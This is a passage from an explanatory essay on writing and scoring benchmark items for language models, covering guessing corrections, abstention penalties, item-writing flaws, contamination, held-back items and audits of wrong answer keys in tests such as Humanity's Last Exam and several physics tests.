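Another way to separate knowledge from test-taking skill is to ask about something that doesn't exist. Griot and colleagues wrote medical questions about an invented organ, the Glianorex. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reprints one that asks which patient is most at risk of "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". Option A describes a man with a strong family history and a known genetic variant. The other three patients have at most one of these risk factors. The last two options are "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

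ChatGPT chose A. According to Hills, even the best model in Griot and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, recognized the limits of its knowledge only 3.7% of the time. Griot and colleagues took this as a failure of metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge.

Hills objects that multiple choice is a bad way to measure that ability, because it gives the model no room to comment on the question. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. It gave the same reply about a disorder that Hills had made up, so it wasn't simply repeating something it had read about the Glianorex.

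Hills's follow-up question shows that the model could recognize the problem, but not that it would have done so unprompted, and a doctor who consults a model may not think to ask. The question is also leading, so to find out how much the answer reveals, a researcher would have to ask the same question about real disorders and count how often the model wrongly calls them fictional.

The exam format is another possible explanation. Test takers normally assume that a question has an answer, and A is the best guess under that assumption. The item also doesn't mention a penalty for guessing. Griot and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model can choose a plausible option without any knowledge of the subject, but weaker evidence that the model can't tell when it lacks knowledge.

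### Correcting for guesses

Test makers have long tried to remove lucky guesses from scores with a formula:

corrected score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing and guesses blindly on the other 40. It will get about 10 of those 40 right, so it will have about 70 right and 30 wrong in total. The corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number it answered correctly without guessing.

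The correction works only if the guesses are blind. If the model can find the key from the options 39% of the time, as the trained model did on MMLU, it will get 15.6 of the 40 right, for a total of 75.6. The corrected score is 75.6 − 24.4/3, or about 67.5, so the model gets credit for 7.5 answers it didn't know. With ten options and the 41% from MMLU-Pro, the total is 76.4 and the corrected score is 73.8. The formula subtracts so little here because blind guesses are rarely right on ten-option items.

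A tester who knew the true success rate of the guesses, g, could use it instead of 1/k:

share known = (share right − g) / (1 − g)

With 75.6% right and g = 0.39, this gives 60% again. But g has to be the success rate on the questions the model answers by guessing, and nobody can identify those from the answers. Choices-only accuracy is a rough substitute, because it covers easy and hard questions alike and some of it comes from real knowledge. People also make educated guesses, so the same problem affects the correction on human exams.

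The correction can change a ranking only when test takers may leave questions blank. If every model answers every question, the corrected score depends only on the number of right answers, so the ranking stays the same.

### Scoring abstention

Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer and a blank both earn zero, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such scoring encourages models to bluff, and proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

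p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, which is a misprint.) The old correction for guessing is the special case where t is 1/k, the chance of a blind guess being right, and the penalty is 1/(k − 1).

The model that knows 60 of 100 answers scores 70 under ordinary scoring if it guesses on the rest, and 60 if it abstains. With t = 0.75, its 30 wrong guesses lose 3 points each, so guessing lowers its score to 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, while abstaining still earns 60.

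Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Nature* in May as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their version of the rule gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, and it rewards the same decisions. In the case study in Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, four frontier models abstained more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

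Moon tested the rule on 12 versions of four small open models, using trivia questions with short answers. With t = 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold, although the rule requires them to abstain more often.

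A model may fail because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to submit it. The models still barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Some gave their own estimate about as much weight as the probability they were told, so the test doesn't isolate their ability to apply the rule.

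Larger models respond more, but not exactly as they should. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B used both its confidence and the stated threshold to decide when to abstain, but gave its confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold. In an experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when it needed only 10% confidence to answer.

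A tester can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question and estimate whether its answer was correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and used a program to discard answers below the threshold. At t = 0.5, the program kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction, but it sometimes scored worse than never answering when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. The method also measures the model and the program together, which is only useful if customers will use both.

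So an abstention score depends on both how much a model knows and how well it decides when to answer. Suppose another model knows 80 of the 100 answers and guesses on the other 20, getting 5 right and 15 wrong. At t = 0.75 it scores 85 − (15 × 3) = 40, less than the model that knows 60 and abstains on the rest. That ranking suits someone who can't check the answers, but it is wrong as a comparison of how much the models know.

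Heavy penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the reference answers on scores. If the list of accepted answers leaves out a correct one, a model that gives that answer loses 1 point under ordinary scoring, but 10 points at t = 0.9, because it gets −9 instead of 1.

### Penalties for people and for models

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber note that tests for people rarely penalize wrong answers, partly because penalties can cause stress or anxiety. They think it is fine to stress language models. Even if they are right, another objection to penalties applies to both people and models. Two pupils may know the same amount and be equally sure of an answer, but one may be more willing to risk losing points. Their scores will differ because of their attitude to risk, which is construct-irrelevant on a test of arithmetic.

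Models can have this problem too. In Moon's experiment, one extra line about the reply format changed how often the models abstained far more than the size of the penalty did. So two models with the same knowledge could get very different scores because they respond differently to the wording.

With a model, though, the tester can measure knowledge and willingness to answer separately by asking each question in one fresh conversation that requires an answer and in others that allow abstention at several thresholds. This is harder with a pupil, who would remember the question from the first attempt.

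## Rules for writing items for language models

An item-writing rule for people deserves a place in a test for models if the problem it prevents also affects models.

| Status | Rule for models | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as for people | Have one defensible key | A test taker who knows the subject may otherwise choose the other right answer |
| Same | Ask one clear, complete question | A wrong answer may otherwise mean only that the test taker misread the writer's intention |
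| Same | Make every distractor plausible | An option that nobody would choose makes guessing easier |
| Same | Leave no clues in grammar, length or repeated words | Clues lead to the key without the ability being tested |
| Changed | Allow a long stem if finding information is part of the construct | Models read quickly, but length can still add an unintended skill |
| Changed | Add options only if they are plausible and wrong | Poor extra options reveal the key or compete with it |
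| Changed | Use "none of the above" as the key in some items and a distractor in others | Models may avoid it or choose it too often |
| Changed | Include irrelevant detail only to test whether models ignore it | Otherwise it adds an unintended skill |
| Changed | Base distractors on models' mistakes as well as people's | Strong models rarely make the usual human mistakes |
| New | State the allowed tools, the answer format and any assumptions | An exam hall settles most of these for people |
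| New | Write fresh items and hold some back | Models may have seen published ones |
| New | Prepare equivalent variants | They help to separate ability from memory and luck with wording |
| New | Check whether the options alone reveal the key | Models can find patterns that writers miss |

### Nineteen flaws

*BenchMarker* provides the broadest evidence on how the old rules apply to models. The toolkit looks for shortcuts by having models guess the missing question, searches for each item online, and checks it against 19 writing rules that Marie Tarrant and colleagues used in a 2006 study of nursing exams.

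| Purpose | Rules | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear question | Unambiguous wording; one focused question; the whole problem in the stem; no unneeded text; no stem built on "not" or "except"; no blanks to fill in; no vague terms such as "often" in the options | "What are social?" |
| Sound answers | Exactly one best answer; plausible distractors | 1.5 as an option for a probability |
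| A simple format | No "all of the above"; no "none of the above"; no options that combine others, such as "A and B only"; numbers in ascending order | 18, 22, 20, 30 and 28 cm, in that order |
| No clues | Options that fit the stem's grammar; options of similar length; no words from the stem in the key; no logical clues; no key that combines elements of the distractors; no absolute terms unless they are true | A stem about when "you return to work" with the key "leave work" |

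For each rule, a language model receives the item, a definition of the flaw and six examples, and decides whether the item breaks the rule. The researchers compared the verdicts of 23 models with 8,042 human labels. They made just under half of these themselves, on benchmark items, and took the other 4,123 from an earlier study of university exam questions. The table shows the best result for each task, next to the accuracy of a program that gives every item the more common label:

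| Task | Best model | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the common label | Cohen's κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding items online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Finding shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing flaws in benchmark items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing flaws in university exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

This agreement is modest, and it is poor on the exams. An older program called SAQUET did better there (κ = 0.48), but its developers had tuned it on those questions. Judging from the published scores, about 70% of the flaws Gemini 2.5 Pro reported in the exams were false alarms, and it reported a flaw in about 12% of the cases where people saw none. At that rate, an item with no flaws would get about two false alarms across the 19 rules. For the audit that followed, the team used the model that agreed best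 with people on each rule, which should have lowered that number somewhat.

### The audit of 12 benchmarks

The researchers ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted an item as unacceptable if it had two or more writing flaws, a convention from education. More than 90% of the items were unacceptable on seven of the benchmarks, including every item from HellaSwag. Items from student exams had fewer writing flaws than items written by crowd workers or models, but more of them were online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites.

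The reported share of unacceptable items is probably too high, because the cutoff is two flaws and the tool may raise two false alarms per item. The comparison between exam items and the others is more trustworthy, because the same judges checked both. HellaSwag has about eight violations per item, clearly more than false alarms could explain. Some of these violations come from its format, though, because its items ask for the ending of a passage and the rules forbid incomplete sentences.

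Ten models then answered the items. Averaged over the benchmarks, they got 75% right on items with two or more writing flaws and 84% on the rest. Bad writing is a likely cause of the lower score, especially where an item has two right answers. But the flaws weren't assigned at random, and the flawed items may also cover harder material. A better experiment would repair the flawed items and give both versions to the same models.

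The researchers also analyzed the items with item response theory and found that the flawed ones had higher discrimination, which test developers normally consider a strength. Perhaps stronger models are better at working out what a badly written question means, so the item measures that skill along with the intended one. Or the well-written items may have been too easy to separate the models.

Removing the items with two or more writing flaws changed the ranking of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Random samples of the same size only swapped second and third place, and removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts did not change the ranking. However, first and second place in the new ranking were only 0.3 percentage points apart. Google's models also judged the items on 12 of the 19 rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro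 was the judge for seven of those. If a model tends to call an item flawed when it has trouble answering the item, removing such items will raise that model's score. Using judges from companies with no model in the ranking would make the result more convincing.

### Messy questions and real use

*BenchMarker* argues that if coping with messy input is part of the task, test makers should add errors such as bad grammar deliberately and know which items contain them, ideally keeping those items in a separate test. This responds to the view that existing errors can stay because real users make them too.

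That is a good answer for grammar and vague wording, but many of the 19 flaws don't resemble real use. Nobody asks a chatbot a question with two correct options when only one counts, or makes the right option longer than the others. Leaving these flaws in a test makes it less accurate without making it more realistic.

To measure the effect of flaws that resemble real use, a tester can write each item twice. The coat question could have a clean version and one that reads as if a customer typed it in a hurry. If a model gets 95% of the clean versions right and 88% of the messy ones, messy wording lowers its score by seven percentage points. An accidental mixture of clean and messy items can't show this effect. The messy versions also need their own scoring rules, because the best reply to a question that leaves out necessary information may be to ask for it.

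### Rules that need adjusting

Haladyna and Downing's advice to keep reading time short protects slow readers and people short of time. A model can read several pages in seconds, and some benchmarks use long stems to test whether it can find what matters in a long text. Unless that skill is part of the construct, the stem should still be short. *Measuring what Matters* warns that complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, which would make these models look worse at the subject than they are.

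The same reasoning applies to irrelevant detail. Shoppers see prices they don't need, so a test of everyday problem solving may well include the price of a hat that goes with the coat. In a test of percentages alone, that price adds a second reason to get the item wrong. To measure the effect, writers can prepare each item with and without the detail.

More options make blind guessing less successful, and reader fatigue isn't a concern with models. But writers have to find enough wrong answers that look right, and four good options are better than ten if six of the ten are weak. MMLU-Pro added model-written distractors to MMLU. *BenchMarker* found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, compared with 10%. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but some of that drop comes from models choosing a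 correct option that the key marks as wrong.

"None of the above" is on the list of 19 flaws, and tests for people avoid it for reasons like the one seen in the quantum computing students, who doubted themselves when it was correct. It can be useful in tests for models because it checks whether they can reject every option. If every four-option item includes it, it should be the correct answer in about a quarter of them, so that a model gains nothing by avoiding it, as GPT-4o often did, or by choosing it too readily.

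Distractors based on human misconceptions remain useful for weak models and for direct comparisons with people. For strong models, writers can collect wrong answers by giving models an open version of the item, as the quantum computing team did with students. The answers should come from several models by different developers, because distractors that match only one model's errors make the test harder for that model than for its competitors and go out of date when its successor is released.

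### Deciding what the items should cover

Clear wording doesn't make a test valid if its items measure the wrong things. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks presented at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

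Some of the weaknesses come from the sources of the items. About 43% of the benchmarks used items from earlier benchmarks, 38% used human exams or other existing material, and 31% used text generated by language models (many combined several sources). Only 17% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. The AIME competition, for example, is a convenient source, but it bans calculators, so its problems contain numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A high score on them doesn't show that a model can cope with larger numbers.

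These figures describe what the benchmark papers reported, which isn't always what the developers did. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately beyond chance (0.52 on a scale like κ). The review also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. But the gaps are wide enough that errors of a few points wouldn't matter.

The review's eight recommendations are to define the construct, measure nothing else, sample the tasks properly, explain any reuse of old data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze their errors and justify the test's validity. It applies them to GSM8K, whose developers say its problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The reviewers suggest rating how much each problem depends on each skill, so that a tester could see whether a model fails mainly on the problems that are hard to read.

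Official guidance is mostly about choosing and running existing tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on draft voluntary guidelines for defining objectives, selecting and running benchmarks, and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's guidance explicitly excludes building new tests, but some of it is useful to item writers. It tells evaluators to define the construct precisely in writing, name what they are leaving out, measure sub-skills separately and read the items themselves where possible. It also warns that automated scoring can skew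 a test toward whatever a machine can score easily.

### Instructions for an expert-reviewed benchmark

Detailed writing instructions are easier to find in individual projects. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on knowledge of English and Kiswahili that matters for teaching young children to read. Language models drafted the items, so the writing instructions were prompts.

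One prompt instructed a model to extract facts from curricula, teacher guides and pupil books, with an example and a page reference for each. A second was used to turn facts about telling forms apart into multiple-choice items, and facts about producing a form into short-answer items. A third was used to check that the stem didn't give away the answer, that the options were plausible and similar in length, and that nobody could solve the item by general reasoning alone. The questions about Kiswahili were in English so that a model wouldn't fail a grammar question because it had trouble reading the question.

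Experts then read every item that remained after these checks and a selection step. Two reviewers in turn dropped 15 of the 150 Kiswahili items and made 19 corrections. Some stems still revealed the answer, despite a rule against it. Other items had several defensible answers, repeated one another or tested a linguist's knowledge instead of a teacher's. The second reviewer, a native speaker, mainly added correct answers that were still missing from the scoring lists after the first review. A single reviewer dropped only three of the 140 English items, but a second might have found more. Finally, the team checked that the keys were spread evenly over the four answer positions.

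### Stating tools, format and assumptions

An item should specify its answer format, and the scoring program should handle answers that don't follow it. The program that Lelièvre and colleagues used could parse only 103 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 137 English answers, of which 95 were right. Marking the unparsed answers wrong would have given the model a score of 69%, but it scored 94% after a language model graded them. Excluding unparsed answers can inflate a score. It would have given the small Qwen3-1.7B 54%, compared with 49% when the grader's readings were included.

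About 21% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* required a structured response such as JSON, a data format that programs can read. The review recommends testing separately whether a model can produce the format, and letting it try again after a formatting error.

An item's instructions should also say which tools the model may use. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't hide its reasoning. Testers who leave out the calculator will get a different score on the same problems. The review suggests that the model could instead give its answer as a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would calculate. Every model would then get the same help.

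Writers also need to decide deliberately which assumptions to state, such as the one about gas volumes in the chemistry test. The stem should state the assumption if the construct is calculation, but can omit it if the construct includes recognizing what a chemist would take for granted.

### Fresh items and held-back items

Searching the web for an item before using it is sensible but doesn't prove the item is new. *BenchMarker* was right 86% of the time when it flagged an item as online, but it missed many items that people found with ordinary search engines. Newly written items are safer. *Measuring what Matters* also recommends adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it from training data, provided they search for the string.

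Keeping items private gives more protection. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this, and also recommends switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it. NIST suggests that developers consider sharing written solutions only on request. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has also started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

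Keeping items private prevents outsiders from finding wrong keys or ambiguous stems. Lelièvre and colleagues compromised by publishing 20 items per language together with all their prompts. Independent experts could also review the private items under a confidentiality agreement.

Testers, too, can overfit to a test by adjusting their prompts until the score looks good. The network's guidance therefore recommends using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls these shares a rule of thumb, and they don't suit short tests. With 135 items, about 34 would be left for the final result, and a score of 90% on them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For a short test, it would be better to tune on separate practice items and keep the whole test for the final score.

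### Rewriting an item

Repairing old items can introduce new flaws. GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, has fewer items with several correct answers (4%, down from 18%) but more whose options don't match the stem's grammar (79%, up from 68%). *BenchMarker* told three models which flaws its toolkit had found in TruthfulQA items and asked them to fix the items. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new flaw. All these numbers come from the same toolkit, which makes mistakes, so some of the new flaws may be false alarms.

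One of the toolkit's finds in MMLU-Pro asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the distractors that a language model added is "does not change". Models split between the two, and those that chose the distractor lost the point for a correct answer. Here is an invented item with the same problem:

> An element emits an alpha particle and then two beta particles. Its atomic number is changed by
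>
> A. zero
>
> B. minus 2
>
> C. plus 2
>
> D. does not change
>
> E. doubles

The atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus. Emitting an alpha particle removes two. In the usual kind of beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron, so each beta particle adds one. The total change is zero, and both A and D are correct.

Deleting D is the obvious repair, but the stem is also ambiguous. In another kind of beta decay, the nucleus emits a positron and loses a proton, which would make the answer minus 4. The stem should say "electrons". It should also ask a complete question, such as how the atomic number of the final nucleus differs from that of the original.

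The distractors should come from possible mistakes. Someone who ignores the electrons gets −2, someone who ignores the alpha particle gets +2, and someone who subtracts one for each electron gets −4. No likely mistake leads to "doubles", so the writer can remove it.

The options are now −4, −2, 0 and +2. The key, 0, is the only one without a sign, much like the entropy answer without a unit. Asking for the final atomic number instead makes the options look alike. But if the original nucleus has atomic number 90, the final one does too, so the key repeats a number from the stem. If the nucleus emits only one electron, the answer becomes 89, and the same mistakes lead to 87, 88 and 91. This changes the original answer but still tests whether someone can keep track of the protons.

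Even these options help a little, because a test taker who avoids the highest and lowest numbers has an even chance of guessing right. Since the answer is a single number, the item doesn't need options:

> A nucleus with atomic number 90 emits one alpha particle. The remaining nucleus then emits one electron (beta-minus decay). What is the atomic number of the final nucleus? Do not search the web or run code. End your reply with the answer as a whole number.

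The writer can produce variants from a formula:

final atomic number = N − 2a + b

N is the starting atomic number, a is the number of alpha particles and b is the number of electrons. The variants should skip cases where b = 2a, because the answer would then be N, which is in the stem. They should all have the same total number of particles, since longer calculations may be harder. A pilot should check that the variants are equally difficult.

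Holding back a few sets of numbers won't protect this item for long, because a model that trains on the published variants can learn the solution procedure. Some of the held-back items should test the same knowledge with a different question. For example, an item could give the atomic numbers before and after the decay and ask how many electrons the nucleus emitted.

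## Checking answer keys and item statistics

A pupil who disagrees with the key to the coat question is almost certainly wrong, because the teacher who wrote the question knows more about percentages. But a strong model may know more than the person who wrote the item, so when its answer doesn't match the key, the key may be wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, at first seemed to get several wrong. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other model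 solved it either, and the intended solution depends partly on a play on the wording.

These errors were found because Astra's answers differed from the key. If Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist, probably nobody would have noticed. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Audits of answer keys

Researchers checked keys by hand well before models reached this level. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators created MMLU-Redux by checking a subset of MMLU, labeling each faulty question with its type of error, and looking up the original source when they could find it. They found enough errors to matter. Attempts to repair the questions automatically worked poorly, even when the error types were supplied.

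Several teams have since audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

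In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole test. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted the question eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and labeled the other 689 uncertain, noting what kind of expert could settle them.

That doesn't mean 73% of the keys were wrong. Many of the repaired items had a faulty explanation, which has no effect on scores, and about half of the answers outside the 668 were fully valid. Still, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% on the text-only questions, and from 14% to 52% on those where the team had changed the question or the key.

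Some corrections are open to dispute. Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects. One item asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is both the draft and the target. The original key was "less than 1", because different hardware routines produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. Both answers look defensible unless the question says whether to count such differences.

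### Who made the mistake?

A mismatch can come from the model, the key, the question or the scoring. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists sort these causes for questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed on four physics tests:

| Test | Failed questions | Flawed question or key | Scoring error | Model error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
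| HLE, physics questions | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures were model errors. One question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed, and its key is 33 nanoseconds. An HLE question about the angles between stars has the key −√2, although the quantity is a ratio of two nonnegative numbers. The correct answer is 2 − √2. On PHYBench, most of the problems came from a program that compares formulas. It gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

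Two of the physicists reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE questions and reached different verdicts on 24. On 13 of those, one blamed the test and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement. The reviewers could see the answer key, the model's answer and an AI-written assessment, any of which could have influenced them.

After the team removed the 86 flawed HLE questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. This rise isn't independent evidence that the questions were flawed, because the model had failed all 86 in the runs used for the audit. Removing that many consistent failures from a test of 202 questions would raise its score to about 82% even if every answer key were correct. The choice of questions may also have helped GPT-5.6-Sol against its competitors. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 percentage points before the audit to three points afterward.

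The results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing because the experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% on nearly the same set.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

HLE's admission process made wrong keys more likely. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Question writers had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organizers rejected it if the models answered correctly. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. A question could pass the model test because it was too hard for the models, or because its key was wrong and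 correct answers were marked as errors.

Suppose authors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key. If the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. All 50 questions with wrong keys stay, because a model that solves them correctly doesn't match the key. They now make up 50 of 240 questions, or 21%. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among the drafts and p is the share of sound questions that models solve, then

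share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

With e fixed at 5%, the problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The denominator is the share of drafts that survive the filter, which test makers can observe. HLE logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them (19%) produced questions that the models failed. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key, about 27% of the surviving questions would have one before human review. This is only a rough illustration, because authors may have tried several versions of the same question.

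The formula assumes that the model fails every question with a wrong key, but a model sometimes matches a wrong key by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's author. If that happens on a fifth of the questions with wrong keys, only 40 of the 50 are among the failures, and their share at p = 95% is 46% instead of 51%. The formula also assumes that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions. They are probably more common among hard ones, which would raise the share.

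Human review can remove many of these errors, but only if the reviewers check the answers. The Decoder reports that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully verify its accuracy. HLE went from 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions, so the reviewers were selective, but a wrong answer to a specialized question can still look plausible.

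Chandra and colleagues avoided the selection effect by keeping problems that models could solve, but their test will soon stop separating the best models. A test maker who needs harder items can still filter them, but should expect a far larger share of wrong keys than in the original drafts and plan for more checking.

Even without a filter, wrong keys make up a growing share of a model's failures as it improves. Ansari and colleagues randomly sampled 100 undergraduate exercises from UGPhysics. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 22 of them, and 18 of those had a flawed question or key. A nearly perfect score on a test with many wrong keys would be suspicious, because a model can only get it by matching the errors, perhaps after seeing the key in training.

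### Finding and correcting wrong keys

The most direct check is to have someone else solve the item without seeing the key. Someone who reads the official solution first is more likely to follow its reasoning and miss an error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and an independent solver makes a mistake on 10% of items. If the solver's wrong answers rarely match the wrong keys, the solver's answers will differ from the keys on about 145 items, including nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys. Experts then need to examine only those items.

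For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems, Ansari and colleagues asked each reviewer to outline their own approach before reading any official solution. CritPt's official solutions weren't available, so the reviewers had to solve those problems themselves. But each problem had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools. If a reviewer adopts a model's mistake, the new key is wrong and favors that model.

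Having an expert solve every item independently is expensive when each item takes a day. Models can help decide which items experts should check first. If models from several developers agree on an answer that differs from the key, the item should go to an expert early. Running the models costs far less than a day of an expert's work, but their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, because models can share mistakes.

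Checking only the questions a model failed biases its score. Replacing a wrong key that the model's answer contradicted can raise the score, while a wrong key that its answer matched stays in the test and still earns a point. In the audits of the four physics tests, the reviewers checked the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed and none of the 252 it passed. Auditing a random sample of the passed questions would show the size of this bias.

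When two experts disagree about an answer, a third should review the item, and sometimes they have to conclude that nobody can be sure of the answer. *HLE-Verified* has a useful "uncertain" category for such items. For the items it repaired, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and an internal team chose between them or combined them. The internal team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models tested on the corrected items, so an adjudicator with no model in the comparison would have been better.

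Test makers should publish each correction with the reason for it. Zhai and colleagues recorded which part of each item they changed and why, so others can challenge decisions like the one about speculative decoding. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of HLE questions. Because several versions are in use, an HLE score is hard to interpret unless the version is named.

A question may need correcting even if its key is right. After the final runs of *TheoPhysEval*, an automated analysis found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions. *TheoPhysEval* changed the scoring to accept each convention the models had used. This was fair to the tested models, but a later model might choose another valid convention, so the questions should state which one to use.

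### Piloting items on models

Test makers can also use statistics to find bad items. They give the items to many models, as they would to people, and calculate each item's discrimination, which is its correlation with the rest of the test. Suppose someone enters C instead of B as the key to the coat question. Weak models that guess will choose C about a quarter of the time and get the point, while strong models will choose B and lose it, so the item's discrimination will be negative.

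Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculated discrimination for 567 MMLU items, using the answers of 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a value of 0.84, and models did steadily better on it as their scores on the rest of the test rose. On two others, with values near or below zero, models with high scores on the rest of the test did worse. The researchers then analyzed 1,000 MMLU-Pro items with 72 newer models. Far fewer had low or negative values, which supports the claim that MMLU-Pro's developers reduced the noise in MMLU. But some poor items survived expert review, and many others were too easy for the newer models.

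Negative discrimination is a reason to read an item, but it doesn't justify deleting the item on its own. With 72 independent models, an item whose true discrimination is 0.2 would have a negative value by chance about 4% of the time, so around 40 of 1,000 such items would be wrongly flagged. A low value can also mean the item measures a different but relevant skill.

Discrimination can miss wrong keys too. If an item requires a numeric answer and its key is wrong, every model may fail it, which leaves no correlation to calculate. This makes discrimination least useful for filtered tests like HLE, where wrong keys are most common. High discrimination doesn't prove that an item is good either, as the flawed items in *BenchMarker* showed.

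### Fitting item response theory to models

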